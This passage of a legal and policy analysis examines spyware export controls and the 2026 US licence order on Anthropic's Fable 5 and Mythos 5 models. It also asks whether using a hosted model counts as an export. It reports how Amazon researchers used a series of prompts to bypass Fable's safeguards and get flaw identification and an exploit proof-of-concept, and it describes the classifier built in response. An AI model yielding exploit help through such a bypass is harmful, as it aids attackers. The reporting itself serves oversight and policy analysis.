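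Plaintiffs have sued to stop the use of Pegasus directly. In October 2025, a US court barred NSO from targeting users of WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, but cut the jury's punitive damages award from $167 million to about $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). In June 2026, Meta accused NSO of new attacks. The judge refused in October to hold NSO in contempt because WhatsApp had not provided enough "clear and convincing evidence" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp had chosen to limit the detail it gave the court.

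In September 2026, a court dismissed another case, brought by journalists at the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro, and their lawyers plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

The German prosecutors mainly have to prove a sale, whereas WhatsApp had to prove who was behind a secret attack. This is one advantage of a licensing offence when the seller is within the prosecutors' jurisdiction.

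### The EU's catch-all

In 2021, the EU adopted a new dual-use regulation that kept the Wassenaar entries and added a catch-all for unlisted surveillance products. The regulation defines "cyber-surveillance items" as products specially designed to monitor people covertly by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. An unlisted cyber-surveillance item needs an export licence if it is or may be intended for use in internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Governments can therefore restrict a new product without waiting for Wassenaar's members to agree on an entry.

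This test depends on the buyer's purpose. The regulation leaves much of the work of establishing that purpose to exporters, who must tell the authorities about risks they discover. Human Rights Watch points out that reporting a risk is against an exporter's interest, because the exporter may lose the sale.

The definition also has a gap. The Swedish company MSAB sells equipment that can bypass a phone's passcode and copy its contents. Sweden's export authority told Human Rights Watch that such tools may fall outside the controls if they are not "specially designed" for covert surveillance. Yet police who openly use one on a journalist's seized phone can still expose the journalist's contacts.

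Even where a product clearly needs a licence, officials can grant one. Human Rights Watch obtained data showing that Bulgaria allowed exports of intrusion software, telecommunications interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022. Researchers had already documented the Azerbaijani authorities' use of such tools against journalists and activists. The data do not identify the exporters. Poland allowed the export of interception systems to Rwanda in 2023. The Polish ministry said it had assessed the risk of misuse and found none, even though Rwandan authorities had used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017.

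EU governments issued 293 licences for cyber-surveillance items in 2024 and refused 13 applications, compared with 330 licences and 20 refusals in 2023. About 96% of the 2024 decisions were approvals, but that does not prove that officials were careless, since companies may not apply when they expect a refusal. The Commission publishes items and destinations separately, so readers cannot tell which products went to which countries.

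Human Rights Watch asked all 27 member states for their data, and only seven supplied it. Twelve, including France, Germany and Italy, refused or did not answer. The Commission told the group that more detailed figures could identify the exporters because so few companies sold these products abroad. The small number of sellers makes the trade easier for officials to supervise, but it has also become a reason to withhold the data that outsiders need to check the officials' work.

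The Commission began a general evaluation of the regulation in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts* (2026).

### Did the control fail?

Ruiu told Threatpost in 2015 that Wassenaar "stops the good guys and doesn't do diddly to the bad guys." Human Rights Watch, which had campaigned for the 2013 control, calls it an important first step but says it has had limited ability to restrict sales. They disagree about whether the control should exist, but both doubt that it did much to the companies it targeted.

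The FinFisher case is the best evidence against Ruiu's view. If the allegations are true, the licensing requirement gave prosecutors grounds to investigate a major spyware company for an ordinary commercial offence, and the company did not survive the investigation. Licensing officers can also refuse a sale or revoke a permission, as Italy did, without proving that anyone has committed a crime. The control gave officials a usable tool, but it has produced few results against a trade that reached dozens of countries.

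That tool was usable because the spyware business had few sellers, they had offices and bank accounts that investigators could find, and their customers were governments that signed large contracts. The companies that host the most capable AI models are also few and easy to find, but most of their customers are strangers who sign up online, with no negotiated contract for an inspector to read.

A narrower definition would have helped HP, but it would not have kept spyware out of Ethiopia. The 2013 entries clearly covered Hacking Team's product, and Italian officials approved its sale to Ethiopia anyway. NSO's main business was in a country that had never joined the arrangement, and its affiliate could get licences in one that had. Both companies had the government permission they needed.

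## What happened when the United States put an export control on a hosted model?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that night. Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard and promised the government earlier access to future models.

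### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a review of AI models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose.

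This part of the order did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing an AI model. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, had secured that limit, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). But another clause preserved departments' existing legal powers, including Commerce's export controls.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before officials had published any procedures for the voluntary review. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software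 flaws. Glasswing partners had been using an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, since April, which may be why the law firm HSF Kramer dates Mythos 5 to that month.

Anthropic expected people to find some "jailbreaks" for Fable 5, or ways of prompting it that bypass its safeguards. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped the company attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had also approved the release, as reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

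### Amazon's warning

On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that the company's researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, pieces together the next two days from several news reports. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative, though one unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its views on the model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, which probably made the warning harder to dismiss.

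Anthropic said the researchers got Fable to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The company first described the method as little more than asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon's concerns centred on such demonstrations, known as "proofs of concept", according to several people familiar with those concerns. The Chicago researcher's calculator document would be an example of a proof of concept.

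Senior officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two sides disagree about what happened. Sacks wrote on X that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. White House officials told Politico that they spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and used export controls as a last resort. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model, and that nobody had told it about a national security threat before then.

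Both accounts could be partly true if officials had complained about the bypass for hours without presenting it as a threat to national security. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Politico also reported that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. That supports the officials on one point, because it means they had asked for a withdrawal before ordering anything.

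### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the is-informed letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg published the text four days later. Anthropic had to apply for "an individually-validated license" before it could export, re-export or transfer either model to any destination or to any foreign person, according to the Bloomberg report *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026).

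*U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, an article in Cyber Security News, reports that Anthropic needed a licence to send a model out of the United States, move it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. It also needed one to release a model to a foreign person inside the United States, even an Anthropic employee. The requirement did not apply to permanent residents, contrary to early reports that only US citizens could keep using the models. It had no end date, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

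Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "military-intelligence end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia.

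The second authority is a poor match for a worldwide ban. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it knows of no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would help. He may have thought that a Chinese or Russian agency could open an account in another country, but he did not give that reason.

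Lutnick named two products, so he did not have to define a dangerous answer. He thereby avoided the objection that stopped the American version of the intrusion-software control in 2015, which was that its definition also covered ordinary research. But naming the products made the control much broader than the concern behind it, which was about answers on software flaws. Anthropic also could not tell from the product names what it would have to change, and other developers could not tell whether their own models might be next.

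On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the criteria for reversing it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. Many lawyers doubted that using a hosted model counts as an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

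### The worldwide shutdown

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans. The requirement took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose by making the order's disruption obvious to American customers. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. That might let it comply more selectively with a similar order.

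The order also risked delaying a fix for the problem that worried the government. As Rozenshtein pointed out, barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the models could exclude some of the researchers needed for that work.

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown. French politicians called the shutdown proof that Europe depended too heavily on American AI. The Trump administration had recently shown that it understood this kind of dependence. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, a national security memorandum issued three days after the executive order told agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system that American personnel relied on. A week later, the administration compelled Anthropic to disable a system that allied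 governments relied on.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Sacks claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Another argued that rival models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's capability level.

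Anthropic tested whether the answers in Amazon's report required a model as powerful as Fable. It found that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem. But Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, saw Amazon's findings and reached a similar conclusion. She wrote that the findings involved only prompts designed to support defensive work, not mass exploitation of the model. If the tests are right, the order could not have kept this demonstration from Chinese intelligence, because a Chinese model could already write it.

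The officials may have worried less about the demonstration than about what else the same method could extract. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable has the same abilities behind its safeguards, so a universal jailbreak would be serious. But Anthropic says that Amazon's method exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The officials appear never to have published an example of the method producing anything that weaker models could not, so "cyber weapon" looks like a considerable exaggeration.

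Officials may have had a second concern. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The claim came from one unnamed person. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got access or how the White House found out. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access in their discussions of the jailbreak and the export controls, and that it does not allow people in China to use its products.

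A Wired report, quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, may concern the same suspicion. The White House had asked Anthropic to withdraw Mythos from SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company in the Glasswing programme, because of alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied immediately. SK Telecom denies having such ties. Tom's Hardware puts its 2024 revenue from China at only about $1.9 million, though its parent group has extensive interests there. According to Wired's sources, this dispute and Amazon's warning convinced the White House that it could not trust Anthropic to protect its strongest models. Officials could have acted on their suspicion of SK Telecom even if it was wrong.

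Critics suspected another motive for the export order. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

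### The exemptions of 26 June and the release of GPT-5.6

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations named in an annex or to their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees could use it again. Bove puts the number of approved organisations at more than 100, all US-based companies or federal agencies.

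Lutnick left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. Taken literally, the two letters allowed a foreign researcher at Anthropic to use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had more safeguards. The exemption makes more sense as a decision about users, because the government knew which organisations would get Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models on the same day, but only to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It had told officials who those partners were, and planned to make all three versions generally available in the coming weeks.

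OpenAI described this arrangement as voluntary, and no public account mentions a licence requirement. But OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's models offline, so it had good reason to agree. HSF Kramer likewise says that a developer might hesitate to decline the executive order's voluntary review if BIS could impose export controls at the last minute. The request to OpenAI kept a new model from most foreign users without anyone having to decide whether access to it was an export. Because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6, no customer lost a model they were already using.

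### The withdrawal and Anthropic's promises

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. He cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic had already restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the letter of 26 June, but it was still working with the government on access for other American and foreign partners after the licence requirement ended.

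Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safety classifier to detect the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable's users get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded access, before release, to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Officials would be able to test both the models and the safeguards. The company would notify them of significant jailbreaks, set up teams to work on shared priorities and provide computing power for government research. It invited outside researchers to report jailbreaks through a new programme and began drafting a common scale for rating their severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

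### What the order achieved

Within hours, Commerce's order had stopped the use of two models, without the department going to court, publishing a rule, or proving that anyone had misused them. The export control also gave officials a strong position in the negotiations that followed. Anthropic's promise of early access closely resembles what the executive order had asked developers to offer voluntarily. But the company had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so it might have agreed to much of this anyway.

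The security benefit is less clear. Anthropic fixed the bypass that Amazon had reported, but its own tests suggest that attackers could get the same help from other models. Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that Fable blocks, was among the models that could identify the flaws and write the demonstration, so attackers might not even have to leave Fable. The shutdown may have given the government time to strengthen its own systems, as one official had wanted, but there is no public evidence that it finished this work in 18 days.

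It is also unclear what evidence supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, or how much that risk had fallen by 30 June. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

An official told Axios in June that any future model reaching the level of Mythos would have to go through the government before release. The review Trump had ordered less than two weeks earlier was voluntary. The House members asked whether BIS had sent, or intended to send, similar letters to other developers. Because such letters can stay private, outsiders might learn of another one only if the recipient announced it or a model suddenly stopped working.

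## Is using a hosted model an export?

The order of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before it exported, re-exported or transferred either model. The Commerce Department's legal authority to stop a customer in Toronto from sending a prompt depends on whether using a hosted model counts as any of these. No court has ruled on this. BIS's own guidance, dating back to 2009, suggests that such use does not count, and a bill that would change that has passed only the House of Representatives.

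### What the letter covered

According to Cyber Security News, the letter tied each restriction to a section of the EAR. The clauses describe moving or releasing the model itself, such as sending it out of the United States "in any manner", and do not mention use over a network.

*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds it unclear whether the letter covered people who used the models online without receiving the weights. Read literally, the letter might have let Anthropic keep serving customers abroad as long as the weights did not move.

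Mayer Brown reads the letter as treating access as a release, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also describes it as targeting "mere usage". Commerce's later conduct supports this reading. Its letter of 26 June exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic's approved partners, who presumably used Mythos 5 through a network connection without holding a copy. They would not have needed an exemption if the earlier letter had restricted only transfers of the weights.

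### The cloud opinions

In October 2008, a company asked whether the EAR applied to businesses that rent out computing power over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that renting out computing power was a service outside the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Providers therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. That advice may help explain why Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality 17 years later.

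BIS attached two qualifications. First, if a provider sends customers a program or unpublished instructions for using the service, those can be exports. Second, § 744.6 of the EAR requires Americans to get a licence for any service they know will directly assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, or missile work in certain countries, even if nothing is exported. This already applies to an AI company that knows a customer is using its model to develop a nerve agent.

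In the second opinion, issued in January 2011, BIS decided that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT administrators who might come across customers' controlled data. This followed from the first opinion, because a provider that isn't exporting its customers' data can't be making a deemed export of it either. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) counts the second opinion among the only formal guidance that any of the main US export agencies had then issued on cloud computing. But the opinion doesn't cover a provider's own secrets, such as a model's weights.

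The third opinion covers the case closest to a hosted model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerned foreign customers who use a program on an American server without downloading it. Some were government agencies that would have needed a licence to receive certain encryption software. BIS found that these agencies could use the same software online without a licence. They sent data to the server and got processed data back, so nobody had exported the software. DeButts (2014), on a technology-law blog, concluded that the three opinions let providers offer such services abroad without needing an export licence.

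However, BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context". One could therefore argue that an answer from a hosted model is itself controlled technology, even if using the model is not an export of the model.

BIS could depart from these opinions. Each answered one company's question, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The company that wrote in 2008 also said that providers could not see what their customers were running, whereas Anthropic supplies the model and has classifiers check the requests. But BIS decided that computing power was a service because no item went to the user, not because the provider couldn't see the customer's work, and Fable's users don't receive an item either.

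Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* notes that a foreigner can do the same things with Photoshop on an American server as with a downloaded copy, yet under this approach only the download counts as an export. BIS's distinction still has a practical basis, because someone who owns a copy can alter it, pass it on and keep using it after the seller objects. Anthropic's customers had no copy of Fable, so they lost access within hours.

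### What counts as a release

For a foreign person inside the United States, the answer depends on whether the provider has released technology or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* says that inspecting an item counts as a release only if it "reveals" one of these to the foreign person. For example, a brief look at a machine on a factory tour does not necessarily reveal how to build it.

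BIS set out this approach in its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). According to Harvard Law Review, BIS wrote that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal anything. Someone who uses Fable sees no weights, source code or description of the model's architecture. The user may learn what the model does well, but that is not the information needed to build another.

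The rule on handing over passwords doesn't change this, because logging in to Fable reveals nothing about the model that would need a licence.

Access to model weights is probably a release of technology, according to Harvard Law Review, and Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. The order's legal footing was therefore strongest against the few foreign Anthropic employees who could open the weights, and much weaker against millions of possible customers.

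### Distillation and the object-code comparison

Commerce could argue that people can copy some of a model's abilities by using it. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce the strong model's abilities, giving someone access might amount to slowly transferring the model.

Harvard Law Review tests this argument against BIS's treatment of ordinary software. Computers usually run object code, a translated version of a program's source code that people can barely read. With enough work, an expert can reconstruct some of the source code from it. Yet § 734.13(a)(2) of the EAR excludes object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make object code a release of source code, the possibility of distillation should not make an answer a release of the model.

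The comparison understates the case against Commerce in one respect. A person with object code has the entire program and can run it, whereas distillation produces a different model, with its own weights, that imitates some of the original's abilities. It would be strange if a foreign engineer in California could receive a complete working program without a deemed export, but a single reply from Fable counted as a release of the whole model.

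The comparison is less useful for customers abroad, because the exclusion covers only deemed exports. Sending object code out of the country is an export, since a copy crosses the border. A customer in Toronto would have to rely on the cloud opinions and the fact that no copy of the model has moved. Excluding object code was also BIS's choice, and BIS could write a different rule for AI models if it showed that distillation is easier than reconstructing source code.

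Even if distillation counted as a transfer, that would not justify the order of 12 June. Commerce could have required a licence for foreign customers who send questions in bulk. Instead it required one before a foreign person's first prompt, when that person had no answers from the model to distil.

### What the statute allows

Commerce has a stronger argument if it starts from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) instead of BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Mayer Brown notes that the act defines technology as information "in tangible or intangible form" that is "necessary" to develop, produce or use an item, while the EAR use the narrower word "required". The EAR do list "models" among the forms technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and was not written with systems like Fable in mind.

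The act's purpose also offers an argument for treating hosted use as an export. Reddie reports that policymakers and security officials increasingly see access to advanced AI as a possible transfer of technology in its own right. A foreign intelligence agency that wants working exploits may not care where the weights are if the model will write them on request.

These arguments show that ECRA lets Commerce control a wide range of things. They offer much less support for the idea that it covers a wide range of activities involving those things. Its licensing provisions cover exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* accepts that export law can reach intangible code, but considers it new to apply powers designed for separate transfers of an identifiable item to a service that anyone can call at any time. Mayer Brown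 adds that the letter never identified which items the two models were supposedly needed to develop, produce or use.

The power over emerging technologies in 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) is likewise a power to control exports, re-exports and transfers, so it can't make something an export that wasn't one already. It does support Lutnick's choice of a letter, because it gives individual notice of a licence requirement as an example of an interim control.

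It also depends on the government having identified the technology as emerging and essential to national security. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps the law requires for that identification, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. Kessler testified in July that is-informed letters need no interagency review, but this does not fully answer the members, who were asking about the identification that has to come first.

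Sanctions law can restrict services. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. According to Harvard Law Review, IEEPA would still have been a weaker basis for the order, partly because it protects "informational materials" and partly because Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

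### A military-intelligence rule for every foreigner

The other provision Lutnick cited, § 744.22(b), also applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers. Even if access counted as one of these, Commerce would have to explain how a rule about military intelligence in particular countries could cover every foreign person.

Its best answer is diversion, the risk that an agency in a listed country could get the item through somebody else, which the provision expressly covers. But a Chinese agency could get almost any online product through a customer in almost any country. If that possibility alone justified a restriction, Commerce could use § 744.22 to restrict anything worldwide, and the list of countries would be pointless. The agency could also use an American's account, and the order did not restrict Americans' accounts.

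Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used is-informed letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters name particular buyers that may be involved in weapons work, and they often precede a public rule, so Commerce eventually has to state its criteria. The Anthropic letter identified no suspect buyer, and Commerce withdrew it without issuing a rule.

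Commerce may have overlooked a better tool in § 744.6, the services provision that BIS described in 2009. It now also covers support for foreign military intelligence, and it does not require an export. BIS had moved toward this approach in 2025, when it warned that giving customers access to advanced chips for training AI models could trigger licence requirements under Part 744. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the warning concerned military-intelligence and weapons uses in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. But § 744.6 depends on what a customer is doing or for whom, so it would support cutting off a suspected intelligence front but not Canada as a whole.

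### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, built its product on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The company sued in the federal district court in Washington, DC, on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order. It said it would also seek a preliminary injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic, which was negotiating with the government, was not a party to the suit.

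According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that the order exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports a further argument, that no export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models. That was true but probably not decisive, because § 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even if it is not on the control list.

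The claim that access is not a release was stronger, since BIS's own guidance supports it. But ECRA exempts Commerce's actions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that lets people challenge agency decisions in court. So Legion would probably have had to show that Lutnick had clearly exceeded his statutory powers, which is harder than showing that he explained himself badly or skipped a step.

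Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access. Federal courts decide only live disputes, and there was no longer an order to vacate. Courts sometimes make an exception for short-lived actions that could recur, and Legion could have argued that Commerce might issue another order and withdraw it before any judge could rule. But its developers had the model back, and continuing the lawsuit would have been expensive.

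Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had always been about more than one company. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes her warning that every company building on American AI faces the same threat until policymakers set clear rules. Commerce has not given up the power it claimed. In July, Kessler told the House committee that BIS could restrict a model if its developer stayed out of the executive order's voluntary review, according to S&P Global.

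### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Its supporters were mainly concerned about Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips but can rent them through cloud providers. Representative Bill Huizenga argued in the House that companies barred from buying the chips should not be allowed to rent them.

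The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, would amend ten sections of ECRA so that Commerce can regulate remote access as it does exports. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's physical location. To count, the access must be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, and the Secretary of Commerce must determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules but would not need their approval.

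Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a narrower version, S. 3519, in December 2025. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office, says the bill covers access to items on the Commerce Control List through infrastructure services such as servers, processors and storage. According to PolicyRisk, the new powers would end after ten years.

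| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Which items? | Anything under ECRA jurisdiction, listed or not | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| What kind of access? | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure services |
| Whose access? | Any foreign person's | Persons tied to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Does the power expire? | No | Yes, after ten years |

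Some House members may not have noticed the difference between the House and Senate versions. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told his colleagues that the bill covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That describes the Senate version, but the House version also covers Canadians.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see the bill as a sign that BIS lacks power over remote access today. The sponsors said much the same, with McCormick stating that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners use advanced chips remotely. This is useful evidence of how Congress understood the law five months before the order. But courts give little weight to bills that haven't passed, and legislators sometimes write an existing power into law just to remove doubt. BIS's published opinions are better evidence, because they come from the agency that now claims the power.

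### Would either bill reach a hosted model?

Neither Fable nor Mythos is on the control list, which no longer has an entry for model weights. The House bill could probably cover them anyway. US jurisdiction covers nearly everything in the United States, including unlisted software and technology, so it covers weights on an American server unless the developer has published them. A foreign person who sends a prompt from somewhere other than the server's location is using those weights through a network connection, and that would include a foreign student in Boston who uses a server in Virginia. Once the Secretary had made the required finding, Commerce could require a licence.

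One of the bill's amendments would extend Commerce's general power to require licences by individual letter so that it covers remote access. But the bill does not change § 4817, the emerging-technology provision that Lutnick cited, so Commerce would have to rely on its general licensing powers instead.

BIS might avoid the dispute over whether a model is an item by pointing to the chips instead. Hosted models run on chips, many of which are on the control list, and every prompt uses them. The House text doesn't require users to control the item or choose the program it runs. Its wording allows BIS to say that a customer who asks for a translation is remotely accessing a processor, though a judge might find that reading strained.

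The Senate bill would not reach an ordinary user of a hosted model. It covers only listed items, and it takes its definition of infrastructure from NIST, the US standards agency. Under that definition, an infrastructure customer rents computing resources and runs software of its own choice on them. A Fable customer uses Anthropic's software, so the bill would not reach that customer even if the weights went back on the list.

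IAPS wants the Senate to add managed services on which customers can "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model, in order to cover companies that train models without renting bare servers. But "operate" might also describe a business that runs a hosted model for its own customers, and the listed chips that run the model could count as the controlled item. IAPS says Congress should set careful limits if it wants BIS to control access to models.

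In mid-2026, both bills were still before the Senate Banking Committee. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* shows no committee vote on the Senate version. Congress could also pass the measure as part of the annual defence authorisation act, as it did with ECRA in 2018. Any version that Congress has not enacted by early January 2027 will lapse. BIS has meanwhile issued its own rule on remote access to chips.

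### Remote access under EU and UK law

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation defines an export to include sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU. The definition also covers "making available" software or technology in electronic form to people outside the EU. When the UK left the EU, it kept a nearly identical definition from the EU's earlier regulation.

Under this wording, a company in Munich may need a licence if it lets an engineer in Jakarta open a controlled drawing on its file server, even before she downloads it. It is less clear whether a company makes software available to someone who can use it but can never obtain a copy. A regulator could reasonably say yes, because the user benefits from the software, or no, because the user receives only the result of running it. Either way, the company would need a licence only if the software were on the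 control list or a catch-all control applied.

Neither system has a general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule. Their ordinary controls depend on where the recipient is, so a Canadian working in Munich can usually read the same drawing as her German colleagues. An order like the one of 12 June would therefore be hard to copy in Europe, at least for foreign staff and customers already there. When the user is outside Europe, the model's answer crosses the border. Officials could then ask whether the text is controlled technology without deciding what counts as access to the model.

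## Can a model's answers be controlled technology?

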